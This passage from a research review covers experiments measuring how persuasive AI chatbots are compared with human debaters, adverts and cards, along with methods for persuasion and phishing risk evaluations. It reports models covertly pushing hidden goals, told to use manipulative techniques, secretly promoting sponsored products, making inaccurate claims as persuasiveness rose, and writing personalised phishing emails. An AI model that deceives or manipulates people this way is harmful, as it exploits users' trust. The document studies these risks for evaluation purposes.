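They then tried to close the gap by training the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Within each experiment, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

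Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. An evaluator who had set bounds of ±2 points in advance could therefore treat the two as equivalent.

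The likely explanation is that the unrestricted AI made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across both human and AI conditions, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants were also largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

The right version of the AI to compare depends on the threat. A campaign that openly runs a chatbot has no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted AI's full lead applies. A scammer whose model poses as a person has reason to slow it down, because producing 300 words in under a second would reveal that it is an AI. In this experiment, the restricted AI seemed more human to the people it talked to. Its tie with elite debaters is the more relevant result for that kind of fraud. The tie is still alarming,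 because a scammer who could never hire thousands of champion debaters can run thousands of copies of a model.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is right for the increase in donations but not for the total amount given. If the control group gave 40p on average (an assumed figure), the AI's group gave about 61p, which is about 1.3 times the 47p given by the canvassers' group.

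In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes, a median of 10 months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead of 1.5 points was still detectable. The ratio of AI's effect to the human persuaders' effect is misleading here, because it rose from 1.8 to almost 5 while AI's effect mostly disappeared. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

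Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, to keep AI-written text out of the human arms. A determined persuader could still retype text from another screen. These restrictions also weaken the human baseline a little, because real campaigners can paste in prepared answers. Given how much speed mattered, the AI's true lead over a well-equipped professional may be smaller than the measured one.

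### Paid crowd workers as the baseline

Most comparisons of AI with human persuaders use humans who are less skilled at persuasion than debaters. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money when they persuaded a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to persuade other quiz takers, and a control group took the quiz alone.

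Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. When the assigned answer was wrong, the rates were 45.7% and 35.4%. The overall difference's similarity to the 8.2 points by which AI beat random laypeople in the later study means little, because one figure is based on quiz answers and the other on movement along an attitude scale.

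Those last two figures give a ratio of 1.3, which understates Claude's advantage. People taking the quiz alone got 30% of the answers wrong, which means that much of what looks like successful deception would have happened without a persuader. Compared with the solo group, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and the human persuaders lowered it by 7.8, so Claude's effect was about twice as large.

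The financial incentives make this a better baseline than unpaid volunteers, but they didn't produce much effort. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The results for debaters and tournament winners suggest that stronger human persuaders would have narrowed the gap but probably not closed it.

A follow-up experiment tested another model, DeepSeek v3, but had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the humans from the first experiment, using only question types that both experiments included. DeepSeek's overall lead, 62.6% to 59.3%, was not significant, though it did better than the humans at arguing for wrong answers. Reusing a baseline saves money, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so differences in who took part could hide or exaggerate a difference between the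 persuaders.

Claude's lead over the humans also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point per question, while the humans' performance stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and quiz takers followed its advice less after they had confidently rejected it once. A trial with a single question would have overstated Claude's lead over ten questions. The baseline therefore needs to give the human and the model the same number of chances, preferably about as many as a real persuader would get.

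The two studies disagree about why AI is more persuasive than humans. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely", and that this statistically explained part of its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used fewer such words than humans did, and that adjusting for them made no difference to AI's advantage. They attribute the advantage to the volume of information AI provides. This explanation has better support because they directly varied the speed and length of the AI's responses, whereas the evidence about wording is only a correlation.

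### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No message, or a neutral chat | Does the model have any effect? |
| A leaflet or generic email | Does it beat cheap methods that people already use? |
| A novice with a search engine | How much does it help someone without skill? |
| An expert | Could it replace or outdo skilled people? |
| The model alone | Does the person using it contribute anything? |
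| The previous model | Has the new release changed the risk? |
| Tools already on the market | What would releasing this model add? |

The right baseline depends on who the attacker is. For a lone fraudster with no experience, the relevant comparison is with a novice, because a model can make the fraudster more dangerous even if it can't match an expert. For a government that already employs skilled propagandists, the useful baseline is an expert, because the government gains nothing from a model that only helps beginners unless it wants to save on salaries or reach more people.

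Readers need to know who the humans in any baseline were. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers report model performance above the human average without defining the humans' level of expertise. Under their standard, developers should describe the participants, how they were recruited, their scores, how the developer got them to do their best, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. These rules were written for chemical and biological benchmarks, but they matter just as much for persuasion, as the range of results in the table of persuaders shows.

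Comparing a new model with the previous one is easy because a developer can reuse the same test, but it can hide gains that add up over several releases. If each of four releases is 1.3 times as effective as the one before, the fourth is almost 2.9 times as effective as the original model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting U for minor updates from benchmark scores and running a new human trial only when the prediction crosses a threshold. That might eventually work for persuasion, but the predictions would have to be based on many completed trials, and their list of published uplift tests includes none on persuasion.

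Comparing a model with tools already on the market is the right way to estimate what one release adds, since a criminal who can't use one model will use another. But if two companies each release a model slightly more persuasive than the other's latest, both can excuse their releases by truthfully saying they added little, while the ability available to criminals keeps rising. A developer can measure both the increase from one release and the total increase by including the same baseline group in every trial, such as novices with no access to generative AI, along with groups using the previous model and rival models.

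## Running a persuasion experiment with human subjects

After choosing a baseline, researchers in most persuasion trials recruit people, ask what they believe, and randomly assign them to talk to the model or see the comparison material. They then record what the participants believe and do, and finally explain what the experiment was really about (the debrief). A poor choice at any step can create a false effect or hide a real one.

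### Recruiting people

Most evaluators recruit through crowd-working platforms such as Prolific, which pay people to take part in online studies. Paid participants may give a chatbot more attention than they otherwise would. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against its users' views on universal basic income. It moved those views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

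The recruits also have to be human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others overstate the danger, though one of them works for Prolific. A milder problem is human participants getting help from a chatbot. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work, which includes persuasion trials. If participants paste the model's arguments into another chatbot, the trial partly measures one model's effect on another.

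*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) screened for this with a short writing test. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated bot check and an attention check. Westwood's result suggests that a good AI agent could pass an attention check.

### Recording the starting belief

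Measuring people's opinions before the persuasion attempt makes the estimate of its effect more precise, because most of the variation in final opinions comes from differences in initial opinions. If initial and final opinions have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for initial opinions removes 64% of the variance in final opinions. A trial with 360 people is then as precise as a trial with 1,000 people and no initial measurement.

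The drawback of asking the same question twice is that people may stick to their first answer to look consistent, or may work out what the researchers are measuring. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the main evidence against this worry comes from only six experiments, all on convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. An evaluator can check for these effects by skipping the first question for a random part of the sample.

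Measuring the starting belief also reveals ceiling effects. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points, however good the argument. For their first set of issues, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten with moderate public support. In the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the chatbots argued against whatever the participant already thought.

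Akbulut and colleagues grouped participants by their starting position. Those who started neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. This method allows for participants who start near the end of the scale and have little room to move, but it hides the size of the change. A move from 96 to 98 counts as strengthening, while a move from 60 to 79 doesn't, and a flip can be a change of 2 points or of more than 50.

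### Assignment, conversation and dropout

Besides deciding who gets access to a model, the computer usually assigns other parts of the experiment, which may include the topic, the side, the model and its instructions. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for 1,000 people in each of eight AI conditions and 2,000 in the control group. The larger control group makes sense because all eight AI conditions are compared with it.

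The main technical risk during the conversation is that the model refuses to argue its side. Chen and colleagues found no refusals in their first experiment and one in their second. A more serious problem is that participants can leave early. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and 30% of people in both groups would end up agreeing with it. If 10% of the chatbot group quit in irritation, and all of them disagreed with it, then 33% of those who remain will agree, and the chatbot will seem to have raised agreement by 3 points. With 3% dropout, the false effect is at most about 1 point.

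In the levers experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that dropout rates differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

Researchers can create the same bias themselves by excluding participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) leaves out conversations in which the participant's messages averaged fewer than 10 characters or their reply times averaged less than 5 seconds. These participants probably weren't paying attention, but some may have been fed up with the chatbot, and excluding those who were makes it look more persuasive.

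### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may respond accordingly, which social scientists call an experimenter demand effect. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying people to match the expectation had no consistent effect. A 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

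This is less reassuring for conversations than for ordinary surveys. After spending nine minutes with a polite chatbot that is plainly trying to persuade them, participants may move a slider a few points just to be polite. Some researchers hide the study's purpose. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their finance and health experiments that they were testing a new AI platform. Others disclose it, as in the belief-tracing study, where participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Comparison material that argues for the same side also helps, because both groups then feel some pressure to agree. Outcomes that require participants to give up something, such as money, help as well, since few people will do that out of politeness.

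### The debrief

A debrief tells participants what was false or one-sided, so it may undo some of the effect that a follow-up survey is supposed to measure. Participants in the levers experiments received a debrief straight after the conversation, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, though more might have lasted without the debrief.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured whether participants changed their decisions after the debrief. Participants chose a free e-book, in some conditions with help from a chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored titles, and then decided whether to keep it or take $1 instead. After learning about the promotion, they could decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had actively pushed sponsored titles, but most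 people who had first decided to keep the book still kept it.

### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The policy experiments used live national issues, such as police use of facial recognition. The finance experiments used safe and risky funds. In the health experiments, participants chose between two supplements, one more powerful and one with fewer side effects. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups.

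About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one option. Another third had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and was told not to deceive or invent facts. The rest talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques.

Afterwards, participants restated their view and received two requests. The first, which cost nothing, was to sign an anonymous petition or consult a financial or health adviser. The second involved a small bonus, which they could donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen mix of funds, or exchange for a trial of the supplement. The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome compared with the cards, with its 95% interval.

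| Domain | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | View strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy | View flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | View strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
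| Finance | View flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Sought advice | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Invested bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | View strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | View flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Sought advice | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Paid for trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

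Thirteen of the 24 intervals lie entirely above 1, and twelve of those come from policy and finance. Nine of the thirteen are for beliefs and four are for actions, so Gemini changed people's beliefs more reliably than their actions.

India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to act in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became firmer in their views. But these comparisons pool the people who talked to Gemini with the people who read cards, so they don't show whether Gemini had a larger advantage over the cards in one country than in another. Google DeepMind released the materials (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*), so other groups can run the experiments elsewhere.

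### Why more manipulation made little difference

Instructing Gemini to manipulate changed its style much more than its effect on participants. The instruction raised the share of policy replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change any policy outcome. Across all three domains, only three of the twelve outcomes differed significantly with and without the instruction: strengthening in finance and both belief outcomes in health.

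Lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation, because if cues were spread randomly across replies, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue 84% of the time with the instruction and 37% without it. A more likely explanation is that ordinary argument produced most of the effect. Both versions argued for one side and hid their goal, and even the manipulative version used no cue in about 70% of its replies.

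The cues may also have worked against each other. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. Akbulut and colleagues revised these correlations after finding a data-filtering error, so the corrected figures are the ones to use. Even these are weak evidence, because the researchers did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested.

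Measurement error may explain some of the missing difference. The language model that counted the cues agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples but was only 57% accurate on a set of difficult cases. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful gain. On policy, about 49% of initial opponents changed sides with the manipulative version, compared with 46% with the other. The 95% interval for that difference is about −3 to +9 percentage points.

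Another gap is that the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The three outcomes that the instruction did affect all come from other domains, where nobody knows how often Gemini used the cues.

### Why the health results ran the other way

In health, the version of Gemini given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually good. They were written as reviews from a focus group ("I was out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results.

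| View strengthened | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading cards | 17% | 47% | 58% |
| After Gemini, told to manipulate | 49% | 56% | 59% |
| After Gemini, given only a goal | 42% | 55% | 50% |

The manipulative version strengthened the most views in health and the fewest in finance, the reverse of the order of its odds ratios. Its odds ratio of 4.76 in finance is therefore high largely because the cards it was compared with were weak there. The cards can't be the reason that the version with only a goal did worse than the manipulative one in health, because both were compared with the same cards.

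On a five-point scale, participants rated the goal-only version 2.8 for being knowledgeable in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. They also found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The ban on inventing facts probably made this worse, because there were no real facts about an imaginary supplement. The funds were also imaginary, but Gemini could still discuss inflation or the risks of technology shares.

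### What makes a model more persuasive

The DeepMind study tested one model, so it can't show which features of a model matter. The levers study, published in *Science* in December 2025, was designed to find out. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations averaging nine minutes. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more than the message did.

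Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two are thought to be the same size. That is more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

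The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect. Adding a second model, which predicted how persuasive each of at least twelve possible replies would be and sent the one it rated highest, did help. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for leading commercial models. It raised a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A safety test of an open model as released can therefore understate how persuasive someone could make it.

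Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

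Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The automated fact-checker rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Its claims were also about 13 points less accurate than those of its less persuasive predecessor.

Falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, its accuracy dropped slightly and its persuasiveness did not improve. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from AISI, the UK institute that helped run the study, suggests that models that make many claims may run out of accurate ones.

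Combining the best model, training and instructions gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A campaign already has ways to persuade voters, so Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with political advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models. In the first, four chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower in-state tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points on average. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points.

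The comparison for the other issue, the minimum wage, failed because the video appeared as a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved those viewers to the placebo group and used an estimate from their earlier study, where a similar video had an effect of 9.7 points. Reweighting that estimate to match the new participants lowered it to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, but the size of their lead over the video is uncertain because it is 7.7 points with the reweighted estimate and 3.9 with the original.

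The second experiment tested newer models but did not include an advertisement. The finding that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements is therefore based on comparing four models from mid-2025 with two videos, one from the same trial and one from an earlier trial. Participants also spent far more time with the chatbots, which wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns.

The second experiment is more useful for comparing models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share of people on its side by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude models also led in the first experiment. All four models did better when they argued for the more left-wing position, but this may reflect differences in the audience, because only people who disagreed with a position heard the case for it.

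Chen and colleagues reused the fact-based instruction from the levers study and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to take a specific step, such as calling their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations where it did this more. The change of opinion could have come first, since a chatbot may suggest action once someone starts to agree. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only with the instruction that worked best on older models would have missed almost half of its effect.

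### What each outcome can show about fraud

These experiments measured very different things:

| Outcome | Study | Compared with | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, 0–100 | Hackenburg and colleagues (levers) | No persuasive conversation | +9.4 pp |
| Changed side on a policy | Akbulut and colleagues | Cards | about +18 pp |
| Signed an anonymous petition | Akbulut and colleagues | Cards | +6.7 pp |
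| Signed a real petition by name | Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Neutral chat | +12.8 and +19.7 pp |
| Chose a sponsored book | Salvi and colleagues | Search engine | +38.8 pp |
| Invested a bonus | Akbulut and colleagues | Cards | +10.3 pp |
| Share of a bonus donated | Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Neutral chat | +4.9 pp |

A shift in opinion is the easiest outcome to measure precisely, and it shows whether a model can make a claim more believable. But a fraudster also needs the target to act, and the techniques that change opinions may not produce action. In the petition experiments, arguing from facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. An evaluator who chose the model's instructions by their effect on attitudes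 would have underestimated its ability to get people to act.

Hackenburg and colleagues go further and report no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. But they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so both results are consistent with a true correlation of 0.5.

Getting participants to change sides is closer to what a fraudster wants, especially in the finance experiment, where the model talked people out of a safe fund or into one. But the money was imaginary, so moving it cost participants nothing.

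The real petitions come closest to phishing, because participants typed their name and email address into a web form after chatting for about seven minutes with a model that hid its aim. But the petitions came from real charities, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The result is therefore more relevant to a scammer who poses as a charity the target likes than to one who has to overcome suspicion.

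The book experiment shows how well a model can steer people without their noticing. When a chatbot pushed sponsored books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of people using a search engine, and only 22% of the chatbot's users reported any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 15% noticed, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 41%. A fraudster would face the same trade-off between pressure and concealment. The choice meant little to most participants, since more than 60% in every condition gave up their book for a dollar.

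Money is the most direct measure, and the results are mixed. Gemini got more people to invest a bonus but had no clear effect on donations to campaign groups. In the contest with professional canvassers, an AI raised giving from a £1 bonus by 21.3p, while the AI in the petition experiments raised it by only 8p. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) recruited three groups of 150 people and asked them how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity. Talking it over with a chatbot or another person made no difference, though both were meant to advise rather than persuade.

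The investment result is the most relevant to fraud, because investment scams also offer the hope of profit. But participants bet about a dollar that the researchers had just given them, on a platform they had little reason to distrust. People may be more careful with their own savings, so the 10-point effect can't be read as the extra share of people a scammer would defraud.

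## Isolating the effect of personal information

In the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues, the click rate for the model's emails was 42 percentage points higher than for a generic scam email. The model wrote new text and also used facts about each recipient, so we can't tell from this gap how much each contributed. If most of the increase comes from the writing, an attacker needs only a model and a list of addresses. If most of it comes from the personal facts, the attacker also needs data on every target, and hiding that data from strangers would reduce the harm.

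### Changing only what the model knows

To separate the two effects, an evaluator keeps the model, topic and message length the same, and changes only the information it gives the model about the target. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) did this with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants gave facts about themselves, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues, while a control group read nothing.

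| Message | What GPT-4 knew about the reader | Rise in support over no message |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing | 6.20 pp |
| Accurately tailored | One to nine true facts | 4.83 pp |
| Falsely tailored | One to nine false facts | 3.12 pp |

The generic message shows how persuasive GPT-4 is without personal information about the reader. The accurately tailored message did 1.4 points worse, so the accurate information didn't help. It did 1.7 points better than the falsely tailored message, and this comparison shows whether the information has to be accurate. Evaluators need the false condition because telling a model to tailor its message can change the writing even when the profile belongs to someone else.

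Neither difference was statistically significant, but the reported P value implies a 95% interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of accurate tailoring, which rules out a gain of more than about one point. Nine facts also worked no better than one. GPT-4 wrote these messages in July 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but the design is still a good template.

### Kinds of personal information

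Different kinds of personal information could help a persuader in different ways. Demographic facts, such as age and party, are in the voter databases that campaigns use. They suggest what a group tends to think, so a model that relies on them may argue against views the person doesn't hold. Personality usually has to be estimated. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) studied political ads tailored to personality, out of concern that software could infer personality from the text a person reads. Stated views are more specific because they include what the person thinks about the issue and why.

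Facts about a person's work and relationships, such as a current project or a colleague's name, are little help in choosing an argument that would persuade that person. But they are useful to a fraudster, because strangers don't usually know such facts.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of personal information matter. Teeny and Matz, who study personality-based persuasion, objected that GPT-4 had barely tailored its political messages, and that "simple sociodemographics" were never likely to help much. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information in practice.

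In the levers study, the large British experiment on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues tested richer personal information. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that also included nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI, or used those details to choose the most promising reply. No method added more than one point. The average gain from personal information was 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, or about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect.

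This experiment didn't test personality, so it doesn't fully answer Teeny and Matz. It also measured only what a profile adds at the start of a conversation. Models without a profile could still learn about participants from their replies, which might explain part of the small difference.

### Gains that depend on the comparison

The main evidence for tailoring by personality comes from models that are now several generations old. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, involving 1,788 people in total. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were significant. In most of the studies, participants rated messages written for different types of people. Extraverts, for example, preferred an iPhone ad written for extraverts to one written for introverts. Matz and colleagues acknowledge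 that, without a generic ad for comparison, this result can't show whether the matching ad became more appealing or the mismatched ad became less appealing.

Their last study did include generic ads. It used the personality scores of 297 people to write each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. In a comparison of the first ad each person saw, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and its readers said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The gains for the sneakers were not significant.

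Length may explain some of the difference for Rome. The three tailored examples that Matz and colleagues printed have roughly 95 to 120 words, while the generic one has about 75.

A much-quoted figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) doesn't isolate the effect of personal information. In the study, 900 people took part in short, structured debates against GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and party. Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than participants whose opponent was a human without them. This comparison changes both the debater and the information, yet *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation.

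GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than human debaters, so the facts raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49). The P value for that comparison was 0.04, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 117%. The true effect could be very small or large enough to double the odds. Each of the two conditions had only 150 debates. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better with them than without them.

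GPT-4's style didn't change when it had personal information, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that the information helped it choose which issues to raise. That choice could matter more in their debates, where GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage, than in a long conversation, where a model has room for every argument. But chance is at least as good an explanation, because the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

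Without an untailored condition, a study can also make tailoring seem to have an effect it doesn't have. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political experiments by other researchers in which every chatbot tailored its answers. Tailoring looked like the most effective strategy until a fourth experiment added an untailored control group and found no significant difference.

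### Newer tests of tailoring

Evidence from newer models is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes mixed results.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals of at most 280 characters, written by GPT-4.5 or people. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were generic. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic ones.

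That gain is weak evidence about AI because GPT-4.5's appeals were the same in both experiments. The difference between the results must come from the new human-written appeals, the new participants or chance.

Yazan and colleagues came closer to holding the argument fixed. In their experiment, 407 people in the UK read an expert recommendation about a flood-defence budget for a fictional city and then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4. The assistant always used the same counterarguments, but for some participants it explained them with references to the person's job, studies or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, these references reduced the shift away from the expert recommendation by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. They did not have this effect when the assistant also used praise and emojis, but that combination was no more persuasive than the plain version.

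The references made the answers about 21 words longer, and their negative effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length and readability. The references also didn't detectably change decisions. In every condition, 54% to 60% of the people who had approved the budget later rejected it.

### Four levels of workplace detail

Phishers use personal facts to make a request look genuine. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US for details of their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them eight simulated phishing emails, two at each of four levels of personal detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, leaving 1,436 ratings.

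| Level | Details the model received | Convincingness, 0–100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each extra level made the emails 2.40 points more convincing (interval 1.29 to 3.51) and raised the odds of choosing the link by 28% (interval 13% to 46%). In absolute terms, the share who chose the link rose by about 3.7 percentage points per level.

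These averages are also based on the assumption that every level adds the same amount. When Francia and colleagues compared each level with level 1, only level 4 clearly increased the intention to click, with an odds ratio of 2.29. The raw percentages give a ratio of about 1.6. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that estimates the change for a given person and accounts for some people being much more likely to click than others.

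More detail also meant fewer reports. The published percentages imply that participants would have reported about 25% of the level 1 emails but only 16% of the level 4 ones. This could help an attacker even if the added detail didn't lead more people to click, because a security team that receives fewer reports has less chance to warn other employees.

The levels differed in more than personal information, because GPT-4o chose a new scenario, tone and sender for each email. In 300 emails, a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker, and people chose the link 47.3% of the time. All 300 were at level 4, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the coworker's name from the effect of the project or the sender.

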